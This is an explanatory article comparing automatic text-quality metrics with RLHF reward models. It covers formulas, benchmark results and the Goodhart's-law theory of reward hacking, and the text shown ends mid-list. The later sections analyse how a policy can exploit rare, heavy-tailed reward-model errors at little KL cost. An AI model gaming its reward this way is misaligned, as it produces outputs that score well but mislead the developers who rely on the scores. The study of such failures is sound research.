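# What the history of automatic text-quality metrics predicts about reward models

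## How text-quality metrics and reward models score text

A text-quality metric automatically gives a piece of machine-written text a number meant to track how good the text is. Researchers in machine translation and summarisation have relied on such metrics since 2002, when Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published the best known one, BLEU, mainly because human evaluation is expensive. Lin (2004) estimated in *ROUGE* that judging summaries by hand on a few questions of language and content, at the scale of one yearly contest, would take more than 3,000 hours. A metric can score summaries at almost no cost.

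A reward model also gives text a numerical score. It is a neural network that developers train on human preferences, then use to score a language model's outputs and train the language model on those scores. Separate research communities developed metrics and reward models, but Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that the two perform the same task. If so, two decades of experience with metrics may help predict how reward models behave.

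### Overlap metrics: BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU compares an output with a reference, which is a human translation of the same sentence. It is based on precision, the share of the output's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in the reference. Without a limit on repeats, a useless output can get a perfect score. If the reference is "the cat is on the mat" and the output is "the" repeated seven times, the single-word precision is 7/7, because every word of the output occurs in the reference. BLEU therefore clips the count, crediting each n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs there twice, so the clipped precision is 2/7.

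The same calculation runs for pairs of words, for triples and for runs of four. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product, and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BLEU multiplies its precisions together, so a single zero makes the score zero. The output of seven "the"s contains no matching two-word sequence, so it scores 0 even though its single-word precision is 2/7. A good translation of a single sentence can also score 0 if it has no matching four-word sequence. Standard BLEU avoids most such zeros by adding up its counts over a whole test set before dividing, and researchers use a smoothed variant for single sentences.

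The brevity penalty (BP) is needed because precision doesn't measure what an output leaves out. The output "the cat" has perfect precision on single words and on pairs. For an output of length c and a reference of length r, BP is 1 when c is greater than r, and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise. An eight-word output keeps 78% of its score against a ten-word reference, while "the cat" would keep 14% against a six-word one. chrF, a later overlap metric, counts overlap in characters instead of words, so two inflected forms of the same word can still partly match.

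ROUGE applies the idea to summaries and emphasizes recall over precision. ROUGE-N divides the number of matching n-grams by the number of n-grams in the reference summary, so it measures how much of the reference the output covers. Lin gives the reference "police killed the gunman" and two candidates, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares one pair of adjacent words with the reference, "the gunman", so ROUGE-2 gives both 1/3, though they mean opposite things. ROUGE-L instead uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. The first candidate shares three of the reference's four words in order and scores 0.75, while the second shares two and scores 0.5.

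ROUGE-L is a weighted mean of precision and recall, but the summarisation contests that adopted it weighted recall so heavily that precision didn't count. Recall has the opposite weakness to precision, because adding words to a summary can gain matches but never lose them. The contests dealt with this by setting target lengths, such as about 10 or 100 words.

### Scores from pretrained models: BERTScore and BARTScore

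Overlap metrics give no credit for saying the same thing in other words. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the reference sentence "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first shares "people like" with the reference and the second shares only "cars".

BERTScore replaces the exact match with a graded one. It relies on BERT, a neural network that learned from large amounts of raw text to fill in missing words. BERT turns every token (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector, called a contextual embedding, which depends on the rest of the sentence as well as on the token itself. BERTScore computes the cosine similarity between each token in the output and each token in the reference. It then matches greedily: every token goes with its most similar counterpart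 in the other text, even if another token has already taken that counterpart. The average over the tokens of the reference is the recall, and the average over the tokens of the output is the precision:

recall = (1 / number of reference tokens) × Σ over reference tokens of the highest similarity to any output token

precision = (1 / number of output tokens) × Σ over output tokens of the highest similarity to any reference token

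The usual score, F1, combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In the example, "imported" can now earn most of the credit for "foreign". An optional weighting gives rare words more influence than common ones. Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues compute the average score b of randomly paired sentences and rescale each score to (score − b)/(1 − b). This makes the scores easier to read without changing any ranking.

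BARTScore drops matching altogether. Its starting point is BART, a pretrained model that takes one text as input and generates another, assigning a probability to each successive token. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, reason that a good text should be one that such a model would readily generate from the source or the reference. Their general formula is a weighted sum of log-probabilities, with equal weights in practice. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis*, a later paper that builds on the metric, published in 2022, gives the form with an average:

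BARTScore = (1/N) × Σ log p(token t of the output | earlier tokens, conditioning text)

If the model assigns three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the score is the mean of −0.69, −1.39 and −0.69, or about −0.92. Scores are never above zero, and a score closer to zero is better.

The score's meaning depends on which text the model is given and which it predicts. Yuan and colleagues assess faithfulness by how likely the output is given the source, which requires no reference. They assess precision by how likely the output is given the reference, and recall by how likely the reference is given the output, then average these two to get an F-score.

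### What human raters record

BERTScore and BARTScore use models trained on text, but not on human judgements of quality. Learned metrics are trained on such judgements, whose form determines what the metrics predict. Most of the data come from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, whose organisers collect human ratings of competing translation systems.

In direct assessment (DA), a rater gives a translation a single score between 0 and 100. Most of WMT's DA raters have not been experts. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error, classify it by type, and label it minor or major. The score is the sum of the penalties, generally 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, so a translation with one major and two minor errors scores 7. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, describe the traditional range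 as 0 to 25, with lower scores better, though recent WMT data with longer passages have no cap.

Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a compromise between the two. Raters mark errors and their severity without sorting them into types, then set an overall score on a slider from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the guidelines for the 2025 competition described 0 as "broken", 33 as "flawed", 66 as "good" and 100 as "perfect". Raters used ESA for 14 of the 16 language pairs that year and MQM for the other two.

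Ratings can also be converted into comparisons. When WMT had few direct assessments per sentence, its organisers used them to form pairs of a better and a worse translation of the same source, and discarded pairs whose scores were within 25 points of each other. Reward models are usually trained on comparisons that raters make directly, by reading two responses to the same prompt and picking one.

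### Learned metrics: BLEURT, COMET and MetricX

A learned metric is a neural network trained by regression to predict human ratings of texts. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) feeds the reference and the text being scored into BERT together. BERT produces one vector for the pair, and a linear layer turns that vector into a predicted rating. Training minimises the mean squared error between predicted and human ratings, and updates the weights of both BERT and the linear layer.

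The WMT training sets that Sellam and colleagues used held 5,360 records for 2017, 9,492 for 2018 and 147,691 for 2019. Because human ratings were scarce, they added a training stage before BLEURT's regression on those ratings. They took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and produced about 6.5 million altered versions by letting BERT fill in blanks, translating passages into another language and back, and deleting words at random. They then trained the network to predict several automatic signals for each pair of original and altered text, including its BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore values and whether one text logically implied the other.

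*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) adds the source sentence to the inputs. It passes the source, the output and the reference separately through XLM-RoBERTa, a model pretrained on many languages, and averages each sentence's token vectors into one. It then computes products and absolute differences between the output's vector and each of the other two, which highlight where the sentences diverge. A small feed-forward network, again trained by minimising squared error, maps the combined features to a score. One version learned from 173,000 translations to predict how much editing a translation would need. Another learned MQM scores from only 12,000 annotated translations of customer-support messages.

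The same paper contains a third version that learns from comparisons. For each source sentence the training data supply a better and a worse translation, and the network learns to place the better one closer to both the source and the reference:

loss = max(0, d(source, better) − d(source, worse) + ε) + the same expression with the reference in place of the source

Here d is the distance between sentence vectors and ε is a margin. Once the worse translation is farther away than the better one by at least ε, the pair adds nothing to the loss. Of the metrics described so far, this version has training data most like a reward model's.

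COMET still needs a reference. Scoring a translation from the source alone is called quality estimation, and *CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) adapted the COMET approach to it. CometKiwi encodes the source and the translation together as one input. Rei, Treviso and colleagues first trained the network on 657,000 samples with direct assessments from the 2017 to 2019 competitions, using references as additional input. They then adapted it to quality estimation using only sources and translations.

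MetricX, a family of metrics from Google, applies the regression approach to larger language models. MetricX-25, the version Google entered in the 2025 WMT competition, is based on Gemma 3, an open-weights language model with 12 billion parameters. Juraska and colleagues converted it from a text generator into an encoder with a regression layer on top, then trained it first on direct assessments from 2015 to 2023 and then on a mixture of direct assessments and MQM scores. They also added synthetic examples of kinds of bad translation that are rare in WMT data, such as fluent text unrelated to the source.

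The input to MetricX-25 includes the type of score to predict (MQM or ESA), the two languages, and any regional variety. In one sample input, labeled as British English, the reference is "It was like having felt a draught from a grave" and the translation differs only in spelling the word "draft". The network accepts a source with or without a reference, so the same weights work as both a reference-based metric and a quality estimator.

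### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

While translation researchers were building learned metrics, reinforcement learning researchers separately developed a similar tool, the reward model. In Gehrmann's account, Christiano and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017 for games and robotics, and Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018 that dedicated reward models should capture human preferences. Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summarisation in 2020. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions, came in 2022.

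A reward model for text takes a prompt and a response as input and outputs one number, r. Developers typically build it from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with a layer that gives a single value. No reference is necessary. Because the training data are choices between responses, the developers need a rule that connects two scores to a choice, and the standard one comes from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

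P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r_a − r_b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 means that a rater would prefer response a 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 raises the figure to 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices of the actual raters as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the following loss over all pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected)

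If the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the other, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training on the pair raises its score relative to the other's by a larger amount. When raters rank several responses instead of choosing between two, each ranking is split into pairs, so a ranking of four responses yields six pairs.

The formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a given prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the loss, so comparisons within prompts don't determine the absolute level of the scores. A reward of 3 therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt, whereas an ESA score of 66 has meaning on its own. Regression metrics take their scale from the raters.

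Reinforcement learning from human feedback puts this score to work in a loop. Developers start with a language model that can already respond to prompts, collect human comparisons between its responses, and train the reward model on them. Then they train the language model itself, which in this role goes by the name of the policy. The policy generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Stiennon and colleagues popularised proximal policy optimisation for this step, an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. A common form of the objective is:

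average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over outputs has moved from that of the starting model. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the starting model, even when moving further would increase the reward.

### LLM judges

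A general language model can also score text without being trained to do so. An LLM judge reads the text and instructions to grade it or to choose between two texts, then writes out its verdict. For the 2025 WMT competition, Lavie and colleagues had 12 publicly available models score translations this way. They used one template resembling the ESA instructions, with no example ratings or further training.

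Judges can also score text in several steps. One entry in that competition, built on a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, first generated seven marks from 0 to 10 for aspects such as accuracy and fluency, then an overall score from 0 to 100. A judge can also replace the human raters who supply preferences for training a reward model, which developers call AI feedback.

### How researchers measure agreement with people

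Researchers test how well a metric tracks human judgement by having people and the metric score the same outputs, then comparing the scores at the system level or the segment level. System-level agreement is how closely the metric's ranking of translation systems matches people's, based on each system's average scores over a whole test set. Segment-level agreement is how closely the metric matches people on individual outputs, such as five translations of the same sentence or paragraph. Agreement can differ between the two levels. If a metric's errors on single sentences are random, they largely cancel in an average over hundreds of sentences, but an error that always favours the same system does not.

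Correlation coefficients are the oldest measure at both levels. Pearson's correlation asks how close the paired scores come to a straight line, which takes account of the size of differences but lets a few outliers weigh heavily. Spearman's correlation looks only at ranks. Kendall's tau counts pairs. In the version that Rei and colleagues used for COMET, a pair is concordant if the metric gives the better translation the higher score, and discordant if it gives the worse one the higher score or ties them:

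tau = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant)

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the metric puts in the same order as the human scores. Four systems form six pairs, so a metric that reproduces the human ranking except for swapping two neighbours has a pairwise accuracy of 5/6, or 83%, and a tau of 0.67. A random ranking scores, on average, 50% on pairwise accuracy and 0 on tau.

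Ordinary pairwise accuracy treats a near-tie between two systems exactly like a wide gap. Soft pairwise accuracy, which WMT used at the system level in 2024 and 2025, corrects for this by comparing degrees of certainty. For each pair of systems, repeated resampling of the test set yields a p-value for the claim that the first system is better, once from the human scores and once from the metric's. The credit for the pair is:

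1 − |p_human − p_metric|

The measure is the average credit over all pairs. If the human scores give 0.45 and the metric's scores give 0.55, both show the systems as almost level, and the metric gets a credit of 0.90, although ordinary pairwise accuracy would count the pair as an error. If the human scores give 0.02 and the metric's scores give 0.45, both rank the systems in the same order but with different certainty, so the credit is only 0.57.

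Human raters often give two translations the same score, but a metric that outputs many decimal places almost never does. WMT's segment-level measure therefore counts correctly predicted ties as successes and treats two of a metric's scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold. The evaluation software chooses the threshold that gives each metric its highest accuracy, a step known as tie calibration. The measure compares only translations of the same source, so predicting which sentences are harder to translate does not improve a metric's accuracy.

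Researchers usually test reward models at the segment level. They set aside pairs of responses with known human preferences and count how often the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. The RewardBench-M benchmark does this with translations, among other material, and tests whether the model can identify which of two outputs human raters scored higher.

### Measuring, choosing and training

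Text-quality metrics and reward models all take in text and return a number or a preference. People use them for three purposes, each with different requirements.

BLEU was built for measurement. A team scores the outputs of finished systems on a fixed test set and compares the averages. Scoring does not change the outputs, though the team may later keep or drop a design because of the scores. The agreement that matters here is system-level, because the team bases its decision on the averages.

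Choosing happens when a system has produced several candidates for one input and needs to deliver a single one. In best-of-n selection, a quality estimator or reward model scores n candidates and the system returns the highest. A metric that needs a reference cannot do this directly, because a sentence that a user has just typed comes with no human translation. Minimum Bayes risk decoding gets round the obstacle by letting the candidates serve as references for one another. The system returns the candidate with the highest average similarity to the rest:

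chosen output = the candidate y with the highest value of (1/n) × Σ metric(y, y′) over the n sampled candidates y′

The metric in that formula can be BLEU, BLEURT or COMET. How well the formula chooses an output depends on how closely the metric's segment-level scores agree with human judgments across one system's outputs, and above all on whether the highest-scoring candidate deserves its score.

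Training goes further and changes the system that writes the text. Language generators ordinarily learn by predicting the next word of human-written examples, although researchers later evaluate them with metrics on whole outputs. Minimum risk training closes that gap by making the metric part of the objective. For each source sentence it minimises the expected loss:

risk = Σ over candidates of P(candidate | source) × loss(candidate, reference)

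The loss can be any metric with its sign reversed. If two candidates have metric scores of 0.8 and 0.4 and each has a probability of one half, their expected score is 0.6. Raising the better candidate's probability to three quarters raises the expected score to 0.7. The procedure needs only the metric's scores, so the metric can be a count of shared words or a neural network. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, applied the procedure to translation systems after their ordinary training, with 12 candidates per sentence and a choice of six metrics. Reinforcement learning from human feedback works in much the same way, but it replaces the metric with a reward model and usually adds the KL penalty.

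A score may be used for one purpose and later for another. BLEURT was published as a metric, then evaluated at WMT, and within about a year other researchers were using it to train translation systems. A score's possible uses depend largely on the texts it takes as input.

| Score | Input besides the output | Human judgements in its training | Can rank candidates when no reference exists |
|---|---|---|---|
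| BLEU, ROUGE, chrF | Reference | None | Only by comparing candidates with one another |
| BERTScore | Reference | None | Only by comparing candidates with one another |
| BARTScore | Source or reference | None | Yes, in the source-to-output direction |
| BLEURT | Reference | Quality ratings | Only by comparing candidates with one another |
| COMET | Source and reference | Ratings, editing effort or comparisons | Only by comparing candidates with one another |
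| CometKiwi | Source | Quality ratings | Yes |
| MetricX-25 | Source, with or without reference | DA and MQM ratings | Yes |
| Reward model | Prompt | Comparisons between responses | Yes |
| LLM judge | Instructions and source or prompt, sometimes a reference | None specific to the task | Yes |

During training, unlike in the other two uses, the texts that the metric or reward model scores keep changing. A test set stays fixed, and best-of-n selection chooses among the outputs of an unchanged system. A policy in training writes different text after each update and moves towards whatever has scored well so far. If agreement with human raters was measured on outputs from the start of training, it was measured on a kind of text that the policy may no longer write.

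## Why reward models might fail as metrics did, and why they might not

In the second half of the 2010s, several years before reward models for text became common, researchers trained translation, captioning and summarisation systems using BLEU, ROUGE and similar metrics as the reward. Some of those systems learned to write disfluent text that scored well. Gehrmann treats this work as the early history of reward modelling. On this view, metrics and reward models are the same kind of thing, and both can reward spurious cues such as length or a confident tone.

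Researchers who work on text-quality metrics and those who work on reward models study the same object and should read each other's papers, but Gehrmann finds that they rarely do. In their 2020 work on summarisation, Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with human preferences but left out the newer metrics based on meaning and the existing collections of human judgements. The InstructGPT paper cites none of the earlier research on reinforcement learning for text generation and does not evaluate its reward model.

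To measure how separate the fields are, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per year from 2021 to 2025 on each of three topics (evaluation metrics, reward models and LLM judges), with about 10,000 citations per topic per year. A citation counted as crossing between fields if the cited paper's title or abstract contained a keyword from the other field, such as "metric" or "reward". Fewer than 10% of citations crossed. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to other work on rewards. In 2025, the papers they cited were 3.6 years old on average, compared with 5.0 years for those cited in metrics papers. Keyword matching is crude, and Gehrmann warns against relying on the exact figures, though smaller samples gave similar trends. A low citation rate also doesn't show whether either field has anything to learn from the other.

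### Two small experiments

Gehrmann tested that question by running a metric on a reward-model benchmark and LLM judges on a metric benchmark. The reward-model benchmark was *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), which Gehrmann calls RewardBench-M. Its translation part uses five translations of each source text, which human translators had rated from 1 to 6. The easy pairs compare the best translation with the worst. The hard pairs come from the three in between, with ratings that are close but at least half a point apart. Gureja and colleagues had tested 25 models, none of them a translation metric, so Gehrmann added CometKiwi, which was then three years old and had only 550 million parameters.

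The table gives accuracy on the hard pairs, in per cent. The averages are plain means of the four directions.

| Model | Type | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi (0.55B) | Metric | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 | 72.3 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | LLM judge | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 | 71.5 |
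| Llama 3.1 70B | LLM judge | 56 | 61 | 67.5 | 85 | 67.4 |
| Eurus RM 7B | Reward model | 59 | 61 | 74 | 82 | 69.0 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | 67 | 60 | 72 | 74 | 68.3 |

CometKiwi beats GPT-4o by six points on translations into Chinese and by seven into German, but loses by 12 and 18 points on translations into English. Each direction has only 100 pairs, so the sampling error on each accuracy is around four points. CometKiwi's lead over Llama 3.1 70B on translations into Chinese is only one pair. The benchmark also resembles CometKiwi's training data, because CometKiwi was trained on WMT ratings and the benchmark takes its source texts from WMT's 2020 and 2021 test sets. These results suggest that a small specialised metric roughly equals trained reward models more than ten times its size at the one task it was built for.

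The second experiment used *SEAHORSE* (2023), a collection of more than 100,000 human judgements of summaries in several languages. Gehrmann gave LLM judges the instructions that the human annotators had followed and asked whether the source article supported each summary. The judges' verdicts had a Pearson correlation of only 0.42 to 0.50 with the human ones, even though the judges included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation was 0.13 for ROUGE-L and 0.59 for a metric trained on SEAHORSE's ratings.

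That training may have taught the metric the annotators' habits as well as their standards. The 0.59 figure also matches the one SEAHORSE reports for its own test set, but the judges saw 7,793 of the 18,330 test examples, so the metric and the judges may have been tested on different examples. More important for reward models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries, while human annotators agreed among themselves on 73%. The two models apparently share a standard that differs from the annotators'. Both experiments date from 2025, and stronger general models have appeared since, so the gaps may have narrowed.

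### A translation metric built as a reward model

One recent metric removes the distinction between the two kinds of score. Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, turned WMT's human ratings into pairs of a better and a worse translation and trained a metric on them with the Bradley–Terry loss. They added a margin, so that a large difference in human ratings demands a large difference in scores:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_better − r_worse − (rating_better − rating_worse))

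One metric started from the same pretrained network as a COMET model trained by regression. On WMT's 2022 data, its pairwise accuracy was 85.8% at the system level and 55.4% at the segment level, compared with 82.8% and 54.5% for the COMET model. A version with 9 billion parameters reached 91.2% and 58.9%, compared with 85.0% and 58.8% for a 13-billion-parameter MetricX.

The recipe also brought over a problem from reward modelling. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the differences between scores, so it doesn't keep them within a fixed range. With this loss alone, ReMedy's scores climbed to an average of 17.2. Tan and Monz then added a penalty for scores above 3 or below −3, which lowered the average to 1.3 and raised accuracy, averaged over the two levels, from 65.9% to 72.9%.

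Tan and Monz then trained a translation model on ReMedy's preferences among a human reference, a GPT-4 translation and the model's own translation. It scored higher on every metric they reported than the same model trained on the preferences of XCOMET, a later member of the COMET family, though on XCOMET itself the scores were only 90.3 and 90.2. These are all automatic scores, so they don't show whether readers would prefer the translations.

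### Where the analogy could break

Reward models and metrics are built similarly but may fail differently, because developers use them under different conditions. The most obvious difference is that reward models lack a reference. A reference ties a score to something a person wrote, so an output that drifts far from it usually loses points. ReMedy can run with or without one. Without it, the 9-billion-parameter version drops from 58.9% to 57.8% at the segment level and from 91.2% to 89.4% at the system level. The loss is small, but Tan and Monz measured it on ordinary translations, not on text from a policy trained to raise the score. Quality estimators such as CometKiwi also lack a reference, so their record is a closer precedent than BLEU's.

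Reward models also cover far more tasks than metrics do. A translation metric judges only translations, while a reward model may have to score an essay, a program and a refusal to help with a crime, so there are more tasks on which it can make errors. When Gureja and colleagues translated an English benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning questions into 23 languages, trained reward models lost more than 8% of their accuracy on average, compared with 3% for LLM judges.

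Some of those judgements, such as whether a refusal is good or bad, depend on the policies of the company that runs the chatbot, so a reward model can be right by one organisation's standard and wrong by another's. Gehrmann concludes that public benchmarks may have little bearing on such models and that the best methods may stay private. This difference doesn't change how likely reward models are to fail, but it weakens the evidence, because most published tests concern reward models that anyone can download.

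Two other differences favour reward models. BLEU has kept the same formula since 2002, whereas developers regularly replace reward models and can retrain them during use on human comparisons of the policy's latest outputs. Retraining addresses the problem that the policy may no longer write the kind of text on which the reward model's agreement with people was measured. But it works only to the extent that raters notice what is wrong with the new outputs, and Gehrmann cites evidence that reinforcement learning can produce errors that people find harder to detect.

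The KL penalty is the other safeguard. Researchers who trained on metrics had a rough counterpart: they mixed the metric's reward with ordinary next-word training. How much the penalty protects depends on the distribution of the reward model's errors.

The strength of today's policies could make reward models more or less likely to fail as metrics did. A modern language model starts out fluent, so it is less likely to collapse into the broken sentences that early metric training produced. But a stronger system can reach high-scoring outputs that a weaker one would never sample. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a simulated running robot that discovered how to cartwheel once researchers improved the optimisation, and beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

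### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The general theory of such failures goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version is that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a proxy (the thing measured) diverges from a goal (the thing wanted).

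Regressional Goodhart requires only random error in the score, because selecting for a high score means selecting partly for quality and partly for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting on a proxy leads to cases where its relationship to the goal is different from usual. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that misreads wind speeds beyond its design limit. A learned metric may similarly misjudge text unlike anything in its training data.

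Causal Goodhart arises from acting on a correlation as if it were causal. For example, long answers may tend to be good because effort produces both length and quality, so a policy that pads its answers makes them longer without making them better.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. The standard example is a story from colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras supposedly led people to breed them. Research teams that tune a translation system to win a competition on BLEU fit this description well. Training a policy on a reward also resembles the bounty, because the incentive shapes the behaviour.

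The categories overlap, and *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what Goodhart had in mind. The second objection has some merit, because under purely regressional error the goal keeps improving, but by less than the score suggests.

Suppose, for example, that each output's score is its true quality plus an error, and that the two are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the best-scoring of 100 outputs has an expected score of 2.51 × √2 = 3.55. Quality and error each account for half of this on average, so the chosen output has an expected quality of 1.77. Choosing by true quality would give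 an expected quality of 2.51.

If the error's standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, the winning output's score would rise to 5.61 and its quality would fall to 1.12, so the apparent improvement would be larger even though the metric was worse. *Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to beat, because someone who knows the size of the error can correct for it. In the original example, halving the winning score gives an unbiased estimate of quality, and the chosen output still has the highest expected quality of those available.

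### Heavy-tailed errors

The example depends on errors becoming extremely rare as they get larger. Suppose that, in addition to the normal error, one output in a thousand triggers a fault that adds between 10 and 1,000 points to its score, regardless of quality. Any output with the fault beats every output without it. The expected results for best-of-n selection are approximately as follows.

| Candidates (n) | Expected top score, normal error only | Quality of the chosen output, normal error only | Quality of the chosen output, with rare faults |
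|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With 100 candidates, there is a 10% chance that at least one has the fault. With 10,000, it is almost certain, and the chosen output is the one with the largest fault. Its quality is only average, so selecting from more candidates improves quality at first but eventually loses the whole gain.

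The rare faults are a crude stand-in for a heavy tail, in which extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of outputs above a score threshold falls back to the average for all outputs as the threshold rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also traces the outcome to the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. It distinguishes a weak law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong law, under which it does harm.

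The KL penalty might seem to prevent this by keeping the policy close to its starting model. Kwa and colleagues show why it need not. Raising the probability of a rare set of outputs from q to α, and leaving the rest nearly unchanged, costs roughly

KL ≈ α × ln(α/q)

If a reward has a heavy tail, where the starting model's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³, scores above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion. A policy that produces them 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of average reward with a KL divergence from the starting model of about 0.16. If it instead produces scores above 100,000 once in 10,000 outputs, it still gains at least 10 points, but the divergence falls to about 0.0025. A rarer, more extreme exploit can therefore achieve the same gain with less divergence. Nearly all of the policy's outputs are the same as before, so their average quality hardly changes. With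 a light tail, where the chance of scoring above t is e^(−t), both policies have a divergence of about 10, so making the exploit rarer and more extreme no longer helps.

The theory is more encouraging for light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty lets true quality rise without bound. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and mostly found distributions close to normal. An automated search for high-scoring strings found nothing worth exploiting in the larger model. Using the best string 1% of the time would have required more than 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. However, the search could cover only a tiny fraction of possible strings, and a light-tailed reward suggests that the error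 is light-tailed but doesn't prove it.

Independence is the less plausible assumption. Earlier experiments had found that true quality fell under heavy optimisation against a reward model, which would not happen if errors were light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are related because the features that inflate a reward model's score also make the text worse. They also show that optimisation can fail even when the error averages zero at every level of quality. If only middling outputs have large errors, the highest scores go to them, and quality stops improving however far the score rises.

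### Unhackable rewards

A proxy that is incomplete but never misleading might avoid these problems. Skalse and colleagues asked when such a proxy exists. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the functions rank any two policies in the set in opposite orders. Ties don't count as a reversal.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the robot follows a fixed list of rooms, a proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because no list scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though it is worth 1 point to the owner instead of 2.

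Even the better proxy becomes hackable when policies can be random. For example, a robot that cleans only the attic, on 90% of days, scores 0.9 on the proxy, while one that cleans only the kitchen, every day, scores 0. The owner values the first at 0.9 and the second at 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all stochastic policies, which choose actions with some probability, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This remains true when only policies that already do well on the proxy are considered. For a finite set of policies, however, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists, apart from trivial cases.

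Ranking finished systems and training a model place different demands on a metric. A competition among 20 finished translation systems involves a finite set, which a metric can in principle rank without reversing any human preference. A language model in training is a stochastic policy with adjustable probabilities, so any reward model that doesn't agree perfectly with human preferences is hackable somewhere.

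The theorem doesn't indicate how likely training is to reach that point. One reversed pair is enough to make a reward hackable, so the definition puts an excellent reward model in the same class as a terrible one, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more forgiving definition, under which reward hacking occurs only when a proxy correlates with the true reward under some base policy, but optimising it leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. By that standard the best-of-100 example involves no hacking, because quality rises by 1.77.

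### Four predictions

Taken together, the history of metrics and the theory give four predictions about reward models that experiments can test.

- Agreement with people should fall when the candidates are all strong. In the worked example, the score ranks two random outputs correctly 75% of the time. If the spread in quality shrinks by half while the error stays the same size, the figure drops to 65%, though the score itself hasn't changed.

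- Optimisation should find blind spots, making undeservedly high-scoring outputs more common in a policy's writing, even if they were very rare at the start. Metrics have such weaknesses already. In tests that Tan and Monz report, COMET preferred a correct translation to one in the wrong language in only about a third of pairs.

- Related scores should be inflated together. Suppose that a second metric's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the metric that picked the best of 100. The second metric would show an average gain of 2.66, when the true gain is 1.77. A metric with independent errors would get the average right.

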